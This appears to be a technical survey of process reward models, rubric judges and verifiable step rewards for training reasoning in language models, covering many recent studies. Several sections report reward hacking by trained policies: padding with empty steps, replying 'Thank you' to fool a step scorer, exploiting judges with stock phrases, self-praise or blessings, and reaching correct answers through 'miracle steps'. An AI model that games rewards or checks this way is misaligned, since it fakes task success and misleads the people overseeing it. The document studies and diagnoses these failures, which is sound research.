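Uesato and colleagues measured how often a correct final answer came with a flawed trace. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model by repeatedly sampling solutions and having the model imitate the best ones. At test time, they drew 96 solutions to each problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Some of their reward models learned from human labels for each step, and others only from whether the final answer was right.

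| Starting point and training | How they selected a solution | Flawed traces among correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few examples in the prompt, then final answers | Outcome-trained model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome-trained model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions, then an outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
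| Human solutions, then a PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The paper contrasts 12.4% for training on final answers with 3.8% for the process-based method. But the method in the third row also rewards only final answers during reinforcement learning, and it reaches 3.7% because the model first imitated human solutions and a reward model then selected among its samples. A reward model trained on human step labels had no visible advantage over one trained only on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-trained models' predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the outcomes. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset, and it probably is to some extent. In short arithmetic problems with whole-number answers, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label are nearly the same.

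The error rates are also noisy. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters have to find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

### Finer credit and sounder reasoning are separate aims

Researchers use step scores for two purposes and often do not say which. One is to assign credit more finely: GRPO could use the scores to reward the parts of a response that helped, even in a group where every answer is wrong. The policy could then learn to reach right answers faster or on harder questions.

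The other purpose of step scores is to favor sound reasoning among correct responses. To do that, they would have to rank a derivation above a lucky guess at the same answer.

Higher accuracy or faster training can show that rewarding individual steps helped the model learn, but showing that its reasoning became sounder requires examining the traces behind correct answers, as Uesato and colleagues did. Most later studies of process reward models (PRMs) in reinforcement learning report only accuracy.

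### Why a harmless bonus cannot favour sound solutions

A classic result explains why the two aims pull apart. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, state it for language models. Let Φ(s) be any score for a state s, here the question plus the steps so far. The shaped reward for moving from one state to the next is

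> R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where R is the original reward and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and is usually 1 in this setting. With γ at 1, the intermediate terms cancel when added up, and the total bonus is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The usual convention sets Φ to zero once the response is finished. Suppose Φ estimates the chance of success, and the question starts at 0.4.

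| Response | Φ after each step | Bonuses | Total bonus | Answer reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound derivation | 0.7, 0.9, 0 | +0.3, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lucky guess | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The derivation gets its bonuses early and loses them at the end. Every response to the question gets the same total bonus, so a correct solution with sound reasoning can't get more total reward than a correct one with unsound reasoning, however accurate Φ is. If GRPO used only these totals, subtracting the group's mean would remove the bonus. Shaping can help only an algorithm that assigns credit step by step, and then only by making learning faster or steadier.

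A reward that is higher for sound solutions than for unsound ones has to change which policies are best. This guarantee then no longer holds, and errors in the step scores can change what the policy learns.

### Ten steps of filler

Reinforcement learning usually adds rewards together, which makes step scores easy to game. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the PRM gives 0.9 to an empty remark like "Let us now consider the problem carefully", adding that remark raises the total from 2.3 to 3.2.

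| Response | Sum | Average | Lowest score | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three steps | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| The three steps and ten remarks | 11.3 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| The three steps merged into one, scored 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One irrelevant sentence, scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Policies have learned all the tricks in the table. Adding ten remarks raises the sum by 9 points but leaves the minimum unchanged, unless the remarks score below every real step. Scoring by the minimum therefore removes the incentive to pad, but it rewards merging steps and, in the last row, not solving the problem at all.

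Gao and colleagues saw this padding when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and added the sum of a PRM's step scores to the accuracy reward. With the accuracy reward alone, accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM added, it dropped to 11.2% after the first pass through the data and later fell further. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, one trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and continued until its total score reached 146. A correct answer earned only 5 points, about as much as five such steps.

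They tested two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so no step can earn a positive score. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Over a whole solution, the differences cancel, leaving only the first step's score plus the answer reward, so filler adds nothing. With both repairs, accuracy was 31.4%, less than a point above training without a PRM. On this model, the repairs stopped the damage but gave little evidence that the scores helped.

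### Summing against taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame summation for most of this gaming. When people use a PRM to pick the best of several finished solutions, they typically judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. Suppose a response has a mistake in its third step:

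| Step | PRM score | Credit when summing from this step on | Credit under the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summation gives even the mistake positive credit, because a well-scored step follows it. The opening gets the most credit, and it is often a plan or a restatement of the question. In the experiments, models trained by summation learned to discuss problems without solving them.

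Summing the PRM's scores for each reasoning step made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapse at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using the minimum score instead, with the same PRM, raised the average to 49.3%, about the same as ordinary RLVR (48.3%). Runs that used the PRM matched ordinary RLVR's accuracy on MATH-500 in only about 30% as many training steps, which is good evidence that assigning credit to individual reasoning steps helps.

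Using the minimum delayed gaming but did not end it. When Cheng and colleagues trained without answer checks, the PRM's scores rose sharply around step 270 while accuracy dropped. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give an empty reply. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it could not penalize a polite phrase for being the whole reply. They saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. With a different baseline for the advantages, the policy instead wrote its whole response as one very long step. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports similar merging of steps under a reward for using fewer steps, and its remedy was to stop training once responses no longer got shorter.

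Checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this collapse, and the average score rose to 53.3%. Most of the gain over ordinary RLVR comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so it is less reliable than it looks. Accuracy on AMC23 was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% under ordinary RLVR. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0% versus 45.3%.

Step scores can be unsafe even when combined with an answer check, if they are weighted too heavily. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM in a run that used both rewards, training collapsed within five updates after the policy started writing long, repetitive responses that still ended in right answers. The answer checker accepted these responses, and the PRM's training data contained no examples of endless repetition.

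### Multiplying instead

Zhang and colleagues avoid padding in another way, which they call conditional reward modelling. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t takes the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that the solution was on course until then. The reward for the step is

> r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

Each step's reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. Ten remarks scored at 0.9 each would lower it by about one point. The rewards add up to log S, where S is the estimated probability that the whole solution stays on course. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from the shaping formula, but log S varies between responses instead of ending at a fixed value, so the guarantee that the best policies stay the same does not apply.

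That leaves room for a preference between correct solutions, but the labels do not train the model to prefer sound reasoning. The method pushes S up for every training solution with the right answer, whatever its steps look like, so it treats a lucky guess as a solution that never went wrong. Because the model learns to predict success, the method helps assign credit more finely.

A process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, worked well for assigning finer credit. With PRM scores and no answer checks in reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% with answer checks alone and 49.7% with both. Ordinary PRM training drifted into repetition and lost accuracy, but these runs did not. Some of the differences amount to only a few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, a score of 43.3% is four more right answers than a score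 of 30.0%.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* explains further why the team dropped process reward models (PRMs): automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale. The team found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged that these advantages did not justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The supplement also states that the team's failures do not show that the approach can't work. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the PRM had poor labels, whether the policy gamed a reward summed over steps, or both.

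*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also reports no benefit from step rewards on either of two datasets at any of three model sizes. The experiments covered several ways to divide a trace into steps, several ways to mix step and answer rewards, and scores from a judge, from rules and from the model's own uncertainty. A signal that looked plausible for linear algebra was very different from one that suited logic.

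*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that a PRM brings back the gameable learned reward that RLVR had removed. The objection is sound, but it is weaker if the step scores can never outweigh the answer check.

### Keeping the answer check in charge

Two designs from 2026 try to guarantee that. PROGRS, from Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the observation that a PRM can give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. In one example, the model had to maximise an expression in four variables and assumed that all four were equal. The argument was tidy and the answer wrong, but it scored 0.736. PROGRS subtracts the average score of the wrong responses in the group, here 0.643, which leaves a bonus of 0.093. Correct responses keep their full scores:

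> Advantage = ordinary GRPO advantage + weight × adjusted step score

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) is stricter and uses the PRM only when every response in the group is wrong. The invented groups below show the difference, with a weight of 0.5 for PROGRS.

| Group | Response | Step score | GRPO | PROGRS | VeriGate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | Right, sound | 0.9 | +1 | +1.45 | +1 |
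| | Right, lucky | 0.5 | +1 | +1.25 | +1 |
| | Wrong, near miss | 0.8 | −1 | −0.85 | −1 |
| | Wrong, nonsense | 0.2 | −1 | −1.15 | −1 |
| All right | Sound | 0.9 | 0 | +0.45 | 0 |
| | Lucky | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| All wrong | Near miss | 0.8 | 0 | +0.15 | Set step by step |
| | Nonsense | 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 | Set step by step |

VeriGate never compares two correct responses, so it can only assign credit more finely. PROGRS does reinforce a sound solution more than a lucky one, even in a group where every answer is right and GRPO provides no learning signal. This seems to be a by-product, since Rezaei Ravari and colleagues leave correct responses uncentred to keep them well ahead of wrong ones, and they measure only accuracy. Their PRM also estimates the chance of success from each step, so its scores again reflect how useful a step is.

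With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training that sampled twice as many responses per question. Without the centring, PROGRS scored 67.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS led on three benchmarks, but an outcome-only run scored higher on the other three, including by 9 points on AMC 2023.

Centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise if it subtracts the same amount from every response. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that their centring has this effect, but they subtract only from wrong responses. This makes wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely, much as a heavier accuracy reward would, so some of the gain may have little to do with the steps. A run with a heavier accuracy reward and no PRM would help to settle this. It would also take much less compute, since the PRM here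 was several times the size of the model it scored.

### What VeriGate adds on hard questions

Groups in which every response fails are common. Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the MATH training questions at the start of training, and at 39.9% after a full pass through the data. In such a group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the response, then normalises these sums across the group, as GRPO does with rewards.

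The headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of VeriGate's performance came from the gate. When the product of the PRM's scores was rewarded instead of the answer, the smaller model scored 14.2% on MATH-500. Adding the gate raised that to 39.6%, level with ordinary GRPO. VeriGate reached 41.6%, but Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, reached 44.4%.

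Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages in their method don't change if the policy learns a trick that shifts or scales all the summed scores for a question in the same way. The proof does not cover padding, which can raise the sum for one response but not the others. The gate limits the damage because the PRM has no influence once one response is right.

The VeriGate paper also claims better reasoning, based on scores from a second PRM that wasn't used in training. This PRM gave VeriGate's responses an average score of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for responses from a model trained on the product of PRM scores. Fewer than 2% of the answers were correct in either case, so we can learn almost nothing from this test about the reasoning behind correct answers. The comparison also has no score for ordinary GRPO.

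Using a PRM to rank correct solutions would require scores that are reliable on hard problems. But Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong PRM's scores tracked correctness fairly well on MATH-500 and much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. A few of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, but if most were sound, a reward based on the scores would discourage good reasoning that looks unfamiliar. PROF, an earlier method that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use for comparison, faces the same risk because it filters out responses whose step scores conflict with the correctness of their answers.

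### Matching the steps of a reference solution

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, examined the reasoning traces. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with written solutions, and varied the reward. For the process reward, a program calculated the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. Responses with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference lost points. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test questions and the trace measures on 45 of them.

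| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Difference in steps from the reference | Steps matching the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33% | 56% | 3.00 | 79% |
| Process only | 64% | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |
| Outcome only | 54% | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61% | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |

In the table, the process-only model was the most accurate, but it had the fewest valid traces and its traces differed most from the reference length. This contradicts the abstract's claim that process rewards produce more valid steps and more suitable lengths than outcome rewards. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the process-only model's long traces. A reference calculation earns credit wherever it appears in a trace, even if the trace as a whole is not a coherent argument.

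Adding 10% of outcome reward appears to have nearly tripled the share of valid traces, from 10 of the 45 to 27. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to which questions were chosen, but each row is a single training run, and a second run might have come out differently. Strangely, the model trained only to match reference steps also matched the smallest share of them. Palandye and colleagues tested two other mixtures for accuracy only. An even split of process and outcome rewards reached 57.4%, and 10% process with 90% outcome reached 49.3%, below outcome rewards alone.

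## Can a judge that reads the whole solution supply it?

A PRM scores steps one at a time, but some faults are visible only in the whole solution, such as a case the argument never covers. A language-model judge can read a complete solution and grade it against written criteria, known as a rubric. The judge writes a short assessment and a score, and a program adds the score to the accuracy reward or replaces that reward with it. Judges miss many flaws in solutions that end in the right answer, so it is unclear whether their grades are good enough to train on.

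### Scoring solutions separately or ranking them

Jia and colleagues tried three additions to outcome-only training, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and questions about images, with eight responses per question. In the first, a PRM that could see the image marked each step true or false, and the average mark became a bonus. In the second, the judge gpt-oss-20b scored the quality of the reasoning in each response separately, from 0 to 1. In the third, the same judge read all the correct responses to a question together and ranked them, with ties allowed.

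A correct response earns one point for each correct response ranked below it and half a point for each tie. A program then puts the points on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the average:

> Score = (correct responses ranked lower + ½ × correct responses tied) / (correct responses − 1)
>
> Ranking reward = score − average score

Suppose three of four responses are right and the judge ranks them without ties.

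| Response | Score | Ranking reward | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, full derivation | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.34 | +0.58 |
| Right, skips a step | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Right, states the answer without deriving it | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | none | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

If the judge had tied the second and third responses, each would have scored 0.25 and received a ranking reward of −0.25. Unlike the agreement rewards, the ranking reward distinguishes a derivation from a bare statement of the answer. It also provides a training signal when every response is correct, a case where GRPO would otherwise have none. But the ranking is only relative, so the best of the three correct responses still gets +0.5 even if all three contain a serious flaw. And if all three are sound, the judge has to rank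 them as tied, or training will penalise one of them for a matter of taste.

The table gives averages over five benchmarks after two passes through the training data.

| Training | Accuracy | Right, but the trace disagrees | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome-only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With the PRM | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
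| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points but barely raised reliability-conditioned accuracy, which excludes right answers that contradict their traces. In the training curves, reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell as the overall inconsistency rate more than tripled. Stopping at the peak would have given about half of ranking's advantage without a judge. The PRM run also levelled off and declined, while the ranking run kept improving.

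On questions with free-form answers, outcome-only training and ranking both reached 44.7% accuracy, but the inconsistency rate was 14.7% with outcome-only training and 2.8% with ranking. Ranking therefore changed the traces without changing accuracy.

The size of ranking's lead is less certain. In a second outcome-only run on the same training data, Jia and colleagues measured a final inconsistency rate of only 8.2% and a reliability-conditioned accuracy of 49.9%, which would cut the lead from 7.3 points to 4.8. Outcome-only training on GSM8K, which contains no images, raised that accuracy to 50.7%.

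It is also unclear how much of ranking's success comes from comparing solutions. The separate scores and the PRM's bonus apply to wrong answers too, so a wrong answer with a perfect score for reasoning earns 1 point, as much as a right answer with a score of zero. Ranking prevents this by always giving wrong answers 0 and right ones at least 0.5. A run that gave separate scores only to correct answers would test whether comparison matters. Jia and colleagues report that ranking rewards were steadier when they repeated the judging four times, with a variance of 0.016 against 0.026. But wrong answers get a ranking reward of 0 every time, so including them would lower ranking's average variance however erratic the judge was.

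The judge that supplied the training rewards read only text, and when it scored traces separately, it was instructed not to count a plausible claim about the image as an error. A trace that misdescribed the image coherently could therefore score well. Another judge, which the paper does not name, produced the headline measure. Using a different measure from the training reward is good practice, but this one tests whether the trace agrees with the answer, not whether the reasoning is valid. The experiment shows that ranking kept traces consistent with their answers, but not whether the traces became sounder.

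### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at validity directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to get right answers in mathematics, then had four annotators examine correct answers with flawed reasoning. The annotators sorted the flaws into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
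| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | The right answer appears after a confused or failed derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the best case | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

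In one example of a miracle step, the model had to find every pair of functions satisfying an equation. It tried two pairs and both failed. It then wrote that it would try a "different approach", gave the correct pair with no derivation, and checked it only for n = 1.

A model may be able to do this because it already has the answer. To test that, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They suspect memorisation from pretraining, though they acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation. Finding the right answer among 64 candidates is also weak evidence that the model already had it.

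Mang and colleagues propose a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote criteria to catch the six flaws, such as whether a solution checks the domain of a function or links each step to the last, and graded sample solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those grades. It scored 0.69 at identifying flawed solutions on F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions caught with the share of flags that were correct. An existing PRM scored 0.38, and a model of the same size given only a general list of flaws scored 0.55. Neither of those had been trained on Gemini's grades, so the rubrics may explain only part of the trained judge's advantage.

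They next used the rubric grade as the reward in place of the answer check, with the same base model and 9,000 training problems. On the 2024 AIME, the chance of at least one right answer with accepted reasoning in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% under outcome-only training to 62.6%. The gap between this figure and ordinary Pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 points to 21.3, which implies that ordinary Pass@1024 rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. About 26 points of the 35.9-point gain therefore came from finding right answers to more problems, and about 10 came from a larger share of the solved problems having acceptable reasoning. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the test has only 30 problems and the judge had 1,024 chances to make a mistake on each.

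The mix of flaws changed as well. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while unverified assumptions fell only from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the longer solutions had more steps where errors could occur. I don't think that is a bad trade, since a harmless error in a real derivation misleads a reader less than an unsupported answer.

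Gemini also did the final grading, so the same model wrote the rubrics, supplied the training grades and judged the outcome. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human experts' and found good agreement (an F1 of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Their small judge was less reliable, and 17.6% of the right answers it gave full marks had flawed reasoning. It also stayed fixed during training, so it could become less accurate as the policy's style changed.

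### Giving the judge a solution to compare

A judge may do better when it is given a worked solution. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 responses that answered image questions correctly but with flawed reasoning, and asked two judges to find the flaws.

| Judge | No reference | Correct answer only | Full reference solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 46% | 50% | 82% |
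| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 51% | 55% | 82% |

Knowing the correct answer hardly helped, which makes sense because every response already had it. The full solution helped a great deal and eliminated the larger judge's lead. However, Lu and colleagues had built the collection from responses that both judges rejected, the smaller one with the full solution in view, so flaws that the smaller judge missed never entered the test. People confirmed the flaws in 95.8% of a sample of 1,000. The collection also contained no sound solutions, so the table doesn't measure false alarms.

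One of the flawed responses correctly counted four horses in a photograph, but it had overlooked a horse on the far left and invented another behind a fence. A judge that reads only text could not have caught these errors.

About 8.9% of the policy's responses in training were flawed in this way. When Lu and colleagues showed the judge the full solution, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 66.7%, and when they showed it only the final answer, accuracy was 64.7%. The difference was largest on We-Math, a set of visual mathematics problems (64.5% against 58.2%), while on another mathematics set accuracy was slightly higher with the answer-only judge. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model on its own responses, up to 30% of which were flawed. Accuracy on We-Math fell by less than 2 points, and on some perception tests it did not fall at all. Lucky reasoning in the training data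 seems to do limited harm to accuracy, which may be why teams that track only accuracy overlook it.

### Grading proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so a reward for proofs has to judge the argument. DeepSeek had deliberately left R1-Zero's reasoning unscored, but in November 2025 it turned to scoring proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning, and that models rewarded for correct final answers are poor at checking proofs, often accepting ones with obvious gaps.

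The team trained a judge, called a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs. This had the same problem as rewarding a solver for its final answer, because a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 earned full reward even if the error it described did not exist.

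Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the criticisms were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second checker's verdict. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores did not become less accurate. That rise is weaker evidence than a fresh human review would be, because the checker that measured it had also supplied part of the reward.

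The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work:

> Reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-criticism)

A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A proof with a fatal flaw earns 0.24 if the self-assessment acknowledges the flaw and describes it properly, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Before this change, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

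The team retrained the verifier between rounds so that it could keep up with better proofs. A program collected many analyses of each new proof, kept the criticisms that most follow-up checks confirmed, and labelled the proof accordingly. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the solutions, so these scores don't depend on the verifier. Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed 64 separate checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its own attempts. AI has since gone far beyond competition problems, but these results are still good evidence that a trained judge can grade difficult arguments well enough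 for a model to learn from the grades.

It is less clear what the result implies for reasoning traces. The verifier grades the proof in the model's final response, not the thinking before it, so DeepSeek could reward rigour in the proof without constraining the thinking. There was also no matching run without the verifier, so it is unknown how much the proof reward contributed.

### What judging costs

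Unlike an answer checker, a judge has to read every solution. In one pass through 29,000 questions, Lu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter judge read about 230,000 responses from a policy a quarter of its size. Scoring the eight responses to each question separately takes eight calls to the judge. Ranking them together takes one call, but the judge still has to read all the correct responses.

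Rubrics move some of the grading work to the start. Mang and colleagues called Gemini once per problem to write a rubric, and their small judge then did the grading during training. They estimate that having Gemini score every step of about ten solutions would have taken about 200 calls per problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 used far more computation to solve the hardest competition problems, though not at each training step. Its search for proofs started with 64 attempts at each problem and 64 analyses of each attempt, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision, and could continue for 16 rounds.

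These costs tempt developers to use cheaper judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Either the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B decided which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of three leading models checked the decisions but had no influence on training.

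With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria this judge newly credited at the first measurement and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, assumed that the answer implied something it had not stated, or accepted a related point as the required one. A judge of mathematical reasoning could make each of these mistakes, for instance by crediting a proof that covers only one of two cases.

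### Stock phrases and self-praise

Some judges fail in cruder ways and accept a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a policy's answer with a reference answer, a simpler job than grading reasoning. They wanted to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first, and found that it depends on two things:

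> Exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time earns about two. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

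In the main experiment, policies exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs, and each time the pattern they exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only 6 of those runs. Policies exploited patterns only on hard questions, where a successful trick, like a lucky guess, gets a larger advantage.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how easily policies could exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to check answers, was right 97.9% of the time, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. They exploited its base model, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns used to exploit the judges in the policy's fine-tuning data. Without this planting, the policy wrote such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs showed no exploitation within 300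 steps.

Blocking the pattern that a policy had exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and then another pattern took its place. Changing the judge worked better. Policies never exploited xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems.

Stylistic features are harder to screen for than a stray bracket, because good answers have them too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and health questions, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight cases.

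Self-praise did the most damage. On a health benchmark, the model scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. Policies learned a feature sooner if it already tended to accompany good responses. On health questions, blessings became dominant at around step 68 and self-praise at around step 460. This matches Egashira and colleagues' finding that a habit can spread by appearing alongside correct answers.

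### When the judge follows a bad rubric

A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge in medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it followed the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

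The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Rubrics for mathematical reasoning can target errors more directly, as those of Mang and colleagues do, but a criterion such as "checks that x is not zero" may still reward a model for writing that it checked, even if it didn't.

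Developers can look for gaming during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares responses from early and late in training, without access to the judge's hidden preference. It placed the start of gaming within 16 steps of the reference point in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Monitors that read each step's responses in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

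Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can reveal a bad judge, though not a bad rubric, without a second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward showed no problem. With the strong judge, it rose until the end of training, even in medicine, where the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubrics.

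## Can the steps themselves be checked by a program?

Judges and learned step scorers make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. In some fields, a program can check intermediate claims instead. Chess software can check whether a move captures a pawn, and a calculator can check whether 12 + 7 is 19. Finding the claims is the hard part, because they may appear anywhere in a free-form trace and in any wording.

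Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, get around this by teaching the model a fixed layout before reinforcement learning. They call the method verifiable process supervision (VPS). For chess, they fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic traces, built from positions that the chess engine Stockfish had analysed. For each of three candidate moves, a trace contains claims about captures, checks and forced mates, the resulting advantage in pawns, the chance of winning and the likely continuation. It ends by naming the best move.

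Because every claim has a fixed place, simple pattern matching can find it during reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the engine on all positions beforehand, so each training step took only about 3% longer than with outcome-only training.

### One move checked by hand

The reward adds a third term to the usual two:

> Reward = format reward + accuracy reward + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

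Here rₖ is the score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, the weights wₖ add up to 1, and λ was 1 in the experiments. The accuracy reward is graded because a separate network estimates the chance of winning after the chosen move.

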